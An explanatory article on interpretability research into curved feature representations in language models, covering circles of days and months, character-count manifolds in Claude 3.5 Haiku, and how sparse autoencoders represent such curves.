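Any circle lies in a plane, so two numbers give a position on it, and one could treat them as two separate features. To decide when that is a fair description, Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature with two or more dimensions is reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that the numbers fall into two parts, a and b, whose joint distribution has either of these forms:

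independent parts: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

parts that do not co-occur: p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, and p₁ and p₂ never overlap. A share w of the inputs therefore lies on a lower-dimensional piece, such as a line, and the rest lie elsewhere. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts. Every place has both, but knowing one helps little in predicting the other, so they count as two features. Dog breeds are an example of parts that do not co-occur, if the model gives each breed its own direction and each input mentions only one breed. A feature that cannot be reduced in either way is irreducible.

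A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible. However one rotates the axes, each point's coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b, and the coordinates are not independent. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two places, so no line contains a noticeable share of the points.

Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature is to being reducible. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is zero when knowing a gives no information about b, so a low index suggests two independent features. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any straight line. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line.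 On artificial data, the best band contained 64% of the points for a feature that was likely a mixture and 18% for one that was not.

Seven separate points score slightly worse on this test than a full circle. The best band around an evenly filled circle contains about 22% of it, while a line through any two of seven equally spaced points contains 2/7 of them, or 29%. Strictly, the definition would count seven exact points as reducible, because two of them lie on a line that misses the other five. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of reducibility their measures give may be subjective. They also point out that the definition is purely statistical and does not depend on how the model uses the feature.

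### Finding circles among an SAE's atoms

An SAE could rebuild a circle from two atoms, but it would need both of them for nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training should favour many atoms spread around the circle, with only a few active at a time. When the researchers trained an SAE with ten atoms on an artificial circle, the atoms spread out in this way, and no set of directions was more natural than another.

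Neighbouring atoms on a circle point in similar directions, so the researchers first group an SAE's atoms by the similarity of their directions. For each group, they run real activations through the SAE and rebuild them using only that group's atoms, leaving out activations that use none of those atoms. This removes most of what other features contribute. They then project the rebuilt points onto pairs of principal components and look for irreducible shapes, by eye or with the two indices. The method recovered two artificial circles from an SAE with 64 atoms, but later work on known manifolds found that similar direction is a poor guide to which atoms belong together.

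The researchers divided about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500. In one group, the days of the week lay around a circle in the correct order. The months did the same in another, and in a third the years of the twentieth century lay in order along a curve. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by a score that combined the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. When they combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. The indices therefore narrow the search, but someone still has to recognise what a group represents.

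In Mistral 7B, an SAE with 65,536 atoms at layer 8 produced about 2,700 groups, and the researchers inspected about 2,000 of them. They again found circles of days and months, but no other interpretable feature that was obviously irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by the search.

Anyone who looks through thousands of plots will find a few rings by chance, and principal component analysis can itself produce misleading arcs, so the order of the labels is better evidence than the shape. Ignoring starting point and direction, there are 360 ways to order seven labelled points around a circle, and almost 20 million ways to order twelve. Both models would be very unlikely to have both the days and the months in the correct order by accident.

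### Adding days by rotation

A circle would be a convenient place to do calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day j at the angle 2πj/7. Its coordinates are

(x, y) = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

Moving k days forward adds φ = 2πk/7 to the angle, whatever the starting day. The new coordinates are

(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Adding two days is therefore always a rotation of about 102.9°. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1°, and turning it by 102.9° gives 360°, which is Monday. On a number line, 5 + 2 gives 7, and the model would need another step to turn that into 0.

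Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every starting day with 1 to 7 days added, and every starting month with 1 to 12 months added.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct days and 12 correct months, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. An orderly shape in a model's activations does not by itself show that the model computes with it.

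Of Mistral 7B's 19 wrong months, 18 were next to the correct one. Landing slightly off on a circle would produce such errors, but slips on a number line would look much the same. Mistral 7B also failed all seven prompts that added seven days. These should have been among the easiest if it simply rotated the starting day, because a full turn leads back to the same day. Eleven of Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong days were "Tuesday", which is hard to attribute to an inaccurate rotation.

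### Moving an activation around the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers changed an activation's position on it. They took the activations at the word for the starting day or month, reduced them to their first five principal components, and trained a linear probe to map these five numbers to the correct point on a circle. They then used the probe to move the activation to the point for another day or month, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, and let the model finish its calculation.

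The researchers measured the change in the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next words. For example, if they successfully moved the day from Monday to Thursday on the circle, the model should favour Saturday over Wednesday when given "two days from Monday". In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded in later layers, after the models had copied the starting day to the last word of the prompt.

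Replacing the first five principal components usually had a smaller effect. However, that comparison kept the rest of the activation, including any other information about the original day, while the circle experiment replaced the rest with an average. The result shows that a position on the circle is enough to determine which day the model starts from, but not that the model uses no other information about the day.

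The probe is also so flexible that, if all five of its inputs vary with the day, a linear map could place the seven days around a circle in a random order and still account for about five-sixths of the variance on average. A further experiment addresses this by using the plane from the SAE search, which the researchers had found without fitting a circle to the prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving activations in this plane changed the average logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (a more negative number means a larger shift towards the new answer). When the researchers applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect, at 0.03. The circle that the SAE found is therefore probably closer to what the model uses.

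Engels and colleagues also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, at 100 different angles. Mistral 7B's answers indicated that it determines the day mainly from the angle.

These experiments establish that the models read the starting day from a circle, but not that they calculate the answer by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Llama model. They found the expected circles at the words for days and months. But to work out six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

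They showed this by copying part of an activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the sum from the month question, or that sum plus 100. It also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. For some questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the experiment showed that it had found the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it into the correct month.

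The addition does seem to involve circles, but these have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A circle with a period of 10, for example, represents the last digit. The same 28 neurons at layer 18 help calculate sums for days, months, hours and plain numbers. A circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

This offers another explanation for one of Engels and colleagues' findings. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, they removed the parts of the activation that depended separately on the starting day and the number of days added, and what remained formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model might use trigonometry to get the answer, but it could instead compute the sum first and then convert it into a position on the circle, as Llama-3.1-8B does. Nobody has shown which method Mistral 7B uses, but its failures with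 seven days make a simple rotation less likely.

### Why words for days and months form circles

If the models do not need circles for the addition, something else must explain why they form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear near each other. They work mainly with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. For words i and j, they calculate

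M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j) / (P_ij + P_iP_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P_iP_j is the probability if they were independent. M_ij is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. Word embeddings approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its pattern when multiplied by the table and changes only in scale, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue (in absolute value, if it is negative).

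Suppose M for two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Its value is c₀ for a day with itself, c₁ for neighbours, c₂ for days two apart and c₃ for days three apart. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

To find its eigenvectors, give day j the number cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/7 and k is a whole number. The days d places before and after day i both have the weight c_d, so together they contribute

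c_d[cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d))] = 2c_d cos(θd) cos(θi)

Adding up the contributions for every distance gives λ_k cos(θi), with

λ_k = c₀ + 2c₁cos θ + 2c₂cos 2θ + 2c₃cos 3θ

Multiplying by the matrix only rescales the cosine, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sin(θj), with the same eigenvalue. For k = 0, every day gets the same number, and subtracting the average removes it. For k = 1, the cosine and sine give each day two coordinates with equal amplitude, which place the days evenly around a circle.

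This circle is the most prominent one if co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance. For example, if c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.2 and c₃ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 1.35 for k = 1, 0.54 for k = 2 and 0.30 for k = 3. If days further apart appeared together more often, a faster wave could have the largest of these eigenvalues, and the days would then lie around the main circle in a different order.

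Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, using 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, and the frequency falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The resulting word embeddings formed the predicted circle, and so did activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a common verb. In Gemma 2 2B, the surrounding text made clear that it was a month, and the circle became rounder over successive layers.

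Days probably fit the assumption less well than months, since "Saturday" and "Sunday" are likely to appear together more often than other neighbours. An approximate symmetry may still be enough. The theory also extends to sequences that do not wrap around, such as years, for which it predicts an open curve with ripples. The word embeddings matched this prediction except for small kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage disturbs the symmetry.

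Embeddings can recover the circle of months from how often each month appears near seasonal words. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". When the researchers set all co-occurrences between months to their chance values, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

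The proposed explanation is that the time of year affects many words. As more seasonal words are added to the table, the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow, and the 144 entries for pairs of months influence the result less. The proofs apply to word embeddings, so the agreement with Gemma 2 2B supports the theory for language models but does not establish that their training works the same way.

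### Seven points or a continuous circle?

A circulant table for seven days produces seven points on a circle. The theory doesn't require any points between them, so it would work equally well if the model couldn't represent late Monday night. In most of Engels and colleagues' plots, the days form separate clumps with nothing between them, and a clustering algorithm that divided them into seven groups would be right.

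Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B places intermediate times in the gaps between days on the circle. They gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day of the week. The day's name comes last so that the model has already read "early" or "late" when it reaches the day. They found the plane of the circle using the day names alone, then projected the activations for the phrases onto it. At layer 30, the early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

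Moving each day forwards around the circle requires a different direction for each day, so one fixed direction for lateness could not produce this pattern. The model must therefore combine the time of day with the particular day, which is some evidence that it represents the week continuously.

The evidence is limited, though. Two phrases per day add only 14 points to the original seven, which leaves most of each gap unexplored. The model might also be blending two neighbouring days, much as soft clustering splits a cell between two clusters. A blend of Monday and Tuesday would lie on the straight line between them instead of on the arc. But the line and the arc are farthest apart halfway between the two days, and even there the line is only 10% closer to the centre, so the two would be hard to distinguish in a noisy plot.

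The test also used layer 30 of a 32-layer model, whereas moving the starting day around the circle had its main effect before layers 15 to 17. The researchers did not test whether the model uses the intermediate positions. The experiments that moved activations to 100 angles could not show this either, because they recorded only which of the seven day names scored highest.

Some words appeared between the named days and months without a special test. In the SAE groups from Mistral 7B, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January, as one would expect from Karkada and colleagues' explanation, in which a position on the circle reflects a time of year that many words share.

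Dates offer a finer test than months. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, passed 365 dates, from "1st January" to "31st December", through one of OpenAI's text embedding models. Projected into three dimensions, the dates formed a loop. The researchers measured distance along the loop by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route between dates through those links. These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates.

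Modell and colleagues measured along the loop because straight-line distance is misleading on a curve. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days between them. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction in the model, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. They prove that if the similarity between nearby directions also depends only on the distance between their values, then lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the original feature. For dates, the length along the curve would then be proportional to the number of days between them, however the curve bends.

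The correlation of 0.97 supports this on the scale of months, but is less convincing for days. If the dates formed twelve tight, evenly spaced clumps, one for each month in the correct order, distances between clumps would correlate with real distances at about 0.97 even if the dates within each clump had no order. Such clumping is plausible because all the dates in a month share its name. A test restricted to dates within the same month, or on either side of a month's end, would distinguish clumped months from ordered days.

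GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years are better evidence for order at a fine scale. The rank correlation between the actual years and their positions along the curve was over 0.99, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, and distances along the curve then correlated with distances on this scale at 0.99. They chose the scale after equal spacing had failed, so the close fit needs confirmation in other models. A continuous sequence of years also doesn't prove that the week is represented continuously, since there are 100 years but only seven day names.

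Modell and colleagues also found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend up and down in a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot hides. The faster waves in the circulant calculation would produce bends of this kind. The bends may help the model, because the next layer can calculate more functions of the day as weighted sums if the curve extends into more dimensions.

### Whether a circle is a linear representation

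Engels and colleagues first released their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They accepted the linear representation hypothesis's claim that an activation is a sum of features, but disputed its claim that each feature is a single direction. In their version, each feature is irreducible but may have several dimensions.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual definition combined two ideas. The first is that features have a single dimension. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that a model combines features by adding their vectors and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. Olah considers the second idea much more important because researchers would have to rethink how they interpret a model's weights if it were false, whereas most of their methods would still work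 if some features had several dimensions.

A circle of days can satisfy both mathematical conditions, because the model can add the day's vector to those of other features and can lengthen it without changing its angle. Each day then lies on a ray from the origin, and the distance along the ray gives its strength. The GPT-2 results fit this description. The first principal component of the groups for days and months mostly reflected intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the overall shape was closer to a cone.

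On this view, one could also describe the circle as infinitely many one-dimensional features, one for each ray. That explains why a linear probe for "Tuesday" can work even if the model represents the week as a circle. Olah thought evidence of continuity would favour treating the circle as a single multidimensional feature, and suggested checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues came close to this test by using phrases about early and late times.

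Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and added "One-Dimensionally" to their title. They now describe their circles as linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, but non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. The change doesn't affect their experimental results, but it narrows the claim those results count against, because an SAE can still rebuild a circle by adding atoms, even though none of those atoms need correspond to a unit that the model itself uses.

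## Counting characters along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The days of the week occupy only seven points on a circle, so they are a poor test of whether a model represents a continuous quantity. The number of characters so far on a line of text takes many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, counts these characters and uses the count to predict where a line will end.

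The character count matters in text with a fixed maximum line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. If the next word would not fit, the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. People can see the margin, but the model receives only token numbers, which do not include each token's length in characters. The researchers removed the line breaks from a range of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

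### A word that is one character too long

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes 9 with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes only 4 with the space and fits on the line.

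The prompt doesn't include the line-length limit. The earlier lines are 49 and 47 characters long, and the next word, "the", would have brought the first to 53, so the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" would fit even with its full stop, yet Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues did not investigate how the model combines several earlier lines into one width.

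The model therefore needs the current count (42) and the line width (50) to estimate the characters remaining (8), which it must compare with the length of the next word (9).

### Ten atoms and one curve

The researchers first looked for discrete units using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers together. Theirs had 10 million atoms. They calculated each atom's average strength at every character count and found ten whose strength changed smoothly and substantially with the count. Each of the ten responds to one range of counts, much as place cells in the brain respond to particular locations. The ranges widen towards the end of the line, and they overlap, so two atoms are usually active at once. At the word "called", one active atom seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 and another to counts of 45 to 65. The true count was 42, which is outside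 the second range, so these ranges are only approximate.

The same activations also trace a curve. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components and twist in a more complicated way in the other three. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten atoms alone, the new averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms' directions.

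The 95% figure applies to the averages, not to individual activations, and averaging can make separate states look continuous. Suppose the model had one state for "about 40" and another for "about 60", and at a count of 50, half the activations were in each. Their average would lie between the two states even though no activation did. But the averages would follow a straight line from one state to the next and turn sharply at each one, whereas the measured curve bends more smoothly than the version rebuilt from ten atoms.

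A linear probe, which reads the count from a single direction, could easily have missed the curve. A helix advances steadily along its axis, so a probe can read the count from that direction and ignore the turns. After layer 1, a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the remaining 1.5% would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, too much to tell 50 from 51. A second kind of probe, trained to choose among the 150 possible counts, also had a typical error of 5 characters after layer 1. The representation becomes sharper in the next few layers.

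### Why the curve bends

A straight line would be the simplest way to represent a count, but if neighbouring counts must be δ apart for the model to distinguish them, 150 counts need a line 149δ long. Large counts would then have much longer vectors than small ones, and models rescale their activations between steps, which removes most of the benefit of length. With the same spacing, the 150 points fit around a circle about 48δ across. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be even more compact while keeping its turns apart. At the other extreme, giving every count its own direction at right angles to the rest would use 150 dimensions for one quantity.

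Squeezing a sharp pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples, which follow from the same mathematics as the circle of months. Suppose each point on a circle should resemble its near neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. The table of similarities is circulant, so it is a sum of waves. Five dimensions have room for a constant and the two slowest waves, each of which takes up two dimensions. If all of these have equal weight, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is

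(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 when the points coincide and 0 when they are 72° apart. It then falls to −0.25 near 104° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall ringing. They found it in the similarities between the average activations for different counts and in the similarities between the directions of the ten atoms.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes rippled curves as optimal because they keep nearby values as distinct as a limited number of dimensions allows. Its simulation placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that Haiku's training produced the curve for this reason, because ripples would appear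 whenever something forces a sharply peaked pattern of similarity into a few dimensions.

### How attention heads build the count

The model builds the curve mainly with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and earlier ones, then adds up the information from each in proportion to its weight. Gurnee and colleagues report that in the first two layers, the heads affect the count about four times as much as the rest of the layer does.

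Each counting head in the first layer roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline. One head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and subtracts from those for 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must be at least about eight tokens long, or about 40 characters at roughly five per token, so the head pushes the count towards 40. It adjusts this estimate downwards if the recent tokens were short and upwards if they were long.

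A single attention head's output lies almost on a straight line. Different heads stop attending to the newline at different points, so the sum of their outputs changes direction several times as the line of text gets longer and forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

### Comparing the count with the width

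Other heads, called boundary heads, detect that the end of the line is near. The activation at each newline token represents the width of the line it ended, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. A boundary head multiplies the current token's activation by one table of weights and the newline's by another, and attends strongly to the newline if the two resulting vectors point in similar directions.

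A circle shows why this needs more than one dimension. Put a count of i characters at the angle αi and a width of k characters at the angle αk, where α is a small fixed angle. If the head turns every count forward by the angle αε, the similarity between count and width is

cos(α(k − i − ε))

This is greatest when k − i = ε, so the head responds most strongly when ε characters remain, whatever the width. A head with ε = 8 would respond equally to a count of 42 on a line of 50 and a count of 92 on a line of 100. If the two values lay on a number line, the head could only multiply them (after shifting or rescaling them). For a count of 42, the product is 2,100 with a width of 50 and 6,300 with a width of 150, so it is larger even though the end of the line is much further away.

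The boundary heads in Haiku turn the curves in this way. Before a head transforms them, a count and a width are most similar when they are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the transformation, each count has a cosine similarity close to 1 with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

One head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same at different distances from the end of the line. For example, the first boundary head's output barely differs between 5 and 17 characters remaining. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs forms an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this curve needs fewer dimensions than the curve for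 the character count because it represents fewer distinct values.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the average activations for characters remaining and for next-word length lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. If we ignore the slight curvature, each combination is a point on a flat sheet, with characters remaining i on one axis and next-word length j on the other. The word fits if

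i − j ≥ 0

The paper gives this as the condition for breaking the line, but its examples show that it is the condition for continuing the line. For "tin", i − j is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. For "aluminum", it is 8 − 9 = −1, so the model should predict a newline. The points where the word fits all lie on one side of a straight boundary, so the model can separate them from the rest with a single weighted sum.

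Gurnee and colleagues took the boundary from the averages and tested it on real text. In 91% of cases, it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen place where a newline was due than to one where it was not. Some errors arise because the test uses the word that actually came next, which the model might not have expected. The researchers acknowledge that their account does not explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

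The same decision can also be described in terms of atoms. The atom with the most influence on the newline prediction was a late one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs were an atom for being near the boundary and an atom for producing the word "aluminum". Other atoms are active only when the next word just fits, and they make a newline less likely.

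### Changing the count and disrupting it

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first removed the subspace containing the curve from the activations at one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but hardly changed elsewhere. Removing the subspace for characters remaining had the same selective effect.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. Write μ₄₂ for the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c for the average at another count c. They replaced the activation a with

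a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

at three early layers. They did this for the last two tokens, with a correspondingly smaller count for the earlier one. The replacement changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they confined it to the six-dimensional subspace. These six dimensions are therefore enough to control the decision, at least in this example. The experiment cannot show whether the curve or the ten atoms describe the model better, because the atoms rebuild nearly the same averages.

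The researchers also used their account to find text that would mislead the model. Some counting heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend instead to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place where a new count might sensibly begin. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended less to the newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

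Any odd insertion might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones that occur in code, such as ">>" and "}}", were much more disruptive, and many of these also changed what the counting heads attended to. This correlation is weaker evidence than the result for "@@", which the researchers predicted from the heads' behaviour before testing it, because code-like characters could also make the model expect code instead of wrapped prose.

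### Two descriptions of the same count

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten atoms and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The model's estimate of the count is either a set of atom strengths or a position along the curve. One can convert between them because the strengths of neighbouring atoms rise and fall roughly like sines and cosines. If two atoms a₁ and a₂ have length 1 and lie at right angles, then

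cos φ a₁ + sin φ a₂

moves along a circular arc from a₁ to a₂ as φ goes from 0° to 90°. If only one atom could be active at a time, the description would lose every position in between. The atoms' strengths are therefore what make the discrete description accurate, and a list of the ten atoms without them would be much less informative.

The discrete description is also more complicated, which the researchers call a complexity tax. For example, suppose ten atoms represent the count and another ten represent the width. Describing one boundary head would mean listing how strongly it connects each of the 100 pairs, and describing three heads would mean listing 300 connections. In terms of curves, each head rotates one curve relative to the other, and three offsets summarise most of what the heads do. Someone reading the 300 connections might not notice the rotation, even if all of them were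 accurate.

But the researchers would probably not have found the curve without the atoms. They had first studied the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They did not know that the model represents line width separately from the current count, or that it does so only at newline tokens. The atoms revealed both quantities. Examples of text that activated the atoms did not show what each atom did, because dozens of them appeared to concern newlines in some vague way. Their roles became clear only after the researchers plotted how strongly each atom activated on text with known line widths. Such a plot requires knowing which quantity to measure, which is harder for properties less obvious than character counts.

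Whether the model itself contains ten units is a separate question. Dictionaries of three different sizes gave atoms with very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues call this division of the curve "in some sense *canonical*". They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes where the ranges begin. The similarity is evidence that the slices are not arbitrary, as it was for the features that persisted across dictionary sizes in embedding models, although some atoms did split. Three of them respond to roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45, but one is active at all line widths, one responds more on long lines and one responds more near the end of the line. The similar ranges could also come partly from the training method. If the same sparsity penalty favours the same amount of overlap on the same curve, dictionaries of different sizes could learn similar ranges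 even if the model uses no such units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that atoms also divide other curves into overlapping stretches.

More direct evidence of discrete units comes from Gemma 3 4B, an open-weights model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the calculation in one part of a layer. It found eight atoms at layer 20 with a clear peak at a particular position in the line. Seven of these closely followed the response of a single neuron in the model. The model's own neurons therefore respond to similar ranges of positions, so these ranges are not merely a product of the dictionary. The result doesn't transfer directly to the ten atoms in Haiku, where attention heads do most of the counting and the curve appears in the first few layers. It also doesn't rule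 out a continuum, because neurons with overlapping responses can represent every position between their peaks.

### Counting in other models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes tests on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The following results come from the layer of each model where a linear probe predicted the count best:

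| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Variance in count explained by probe | Variance of averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 36% | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of newlines correctly, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. A readable character count is also not enough for a model to predict newlines well. The probe works about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts newlines far more often.

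The curves in these models seem simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variance in three dimensions instead of six. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the points make roughly one turn over the 150 characters of a line. As with the days and months, an arc in a plot of principal components is weak evidence by itself, but SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also contain atoms that peak at different positions across nearly the whole line. T-Tech showed where the count can be read from the models but did not intervene on them.

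In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, the average activations form a helix, and three principal components hold 96.8% of their variance. Removing these three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They also compared individual tokens with an ideal helix, which accounted for 69% of the variance in the three dimensions they measured. This comparison is better evidence of a continuous curve than the averages alone.

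Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations closer to the ideal helix, without training on where the line breaks should go. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have changed something besides the position on the helix, so a more regular curve does not by itself explain the improvement.

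These replications make it unlikely that the curve is peculiar to Haiku. But the detailed account of how heads build the count, compare it with the width and arrange the final decision still comes from one model. The researchers also left out documents whose line width varies and cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible. They chose the task partly because models perform it well and often encounter it in training, which they think may explain why the representations were so clear. Haiku seems to use similar curves for the row and column numbers of tables, but these are also ordered quantities with known values. The atoms and the curve may agree less closely for properties that are harder to measure.

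## How sparse autoencoders represent known curves and surfaces

Gurnee and colleagues could read the character count from ten atoms, but other continuous features may not divide so neatly. To find out how SAEs usually represent such features, researchers train SAEs on shapes they generated, or test them on quantities with known values, such as years and temperatures. One can work out by hand how an SAE could represent the simplest shape, a circle.

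### How many atoms a circle needs

Suppose the points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and n atoms of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions around it. If only one atom may be active, the SAE can rebuild only points along the atoms' directions. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, where the error is

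sin(π/n)

When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs each point on a circle with a single atom, seven evenly spaced atoms leave a worst-case error of 0.43 times the radius, and it takes 32 atoms to bring the error below 0.1. Seven atoms still explain 93.5% of the circle's variance, because most points are closer to an atom than the worst ones are. If the model uses only seven points on the circle, one for each day of the week, seven atoms can reconstruct them perfectly.

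If two atoms may be active, three are enough for the whole circle. Put them 120° apart. A point at an angle φ from atom a₁, on the side of atom a₂, is exactly

[sin(120° − φ) a₁ + sin φ a₂] / sin 120°

Two atoms would be enough if strengths could be negative, but ReLU prevents that, so their sums fill only the wedge between them. An ordinary SAE encoder can't compute the exact strengths for three atoms, because it calculates each strength from a single weighted sum and a cut-off. It can compute exact strengths for four atoms that point in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes, and at most two of these are active at once.

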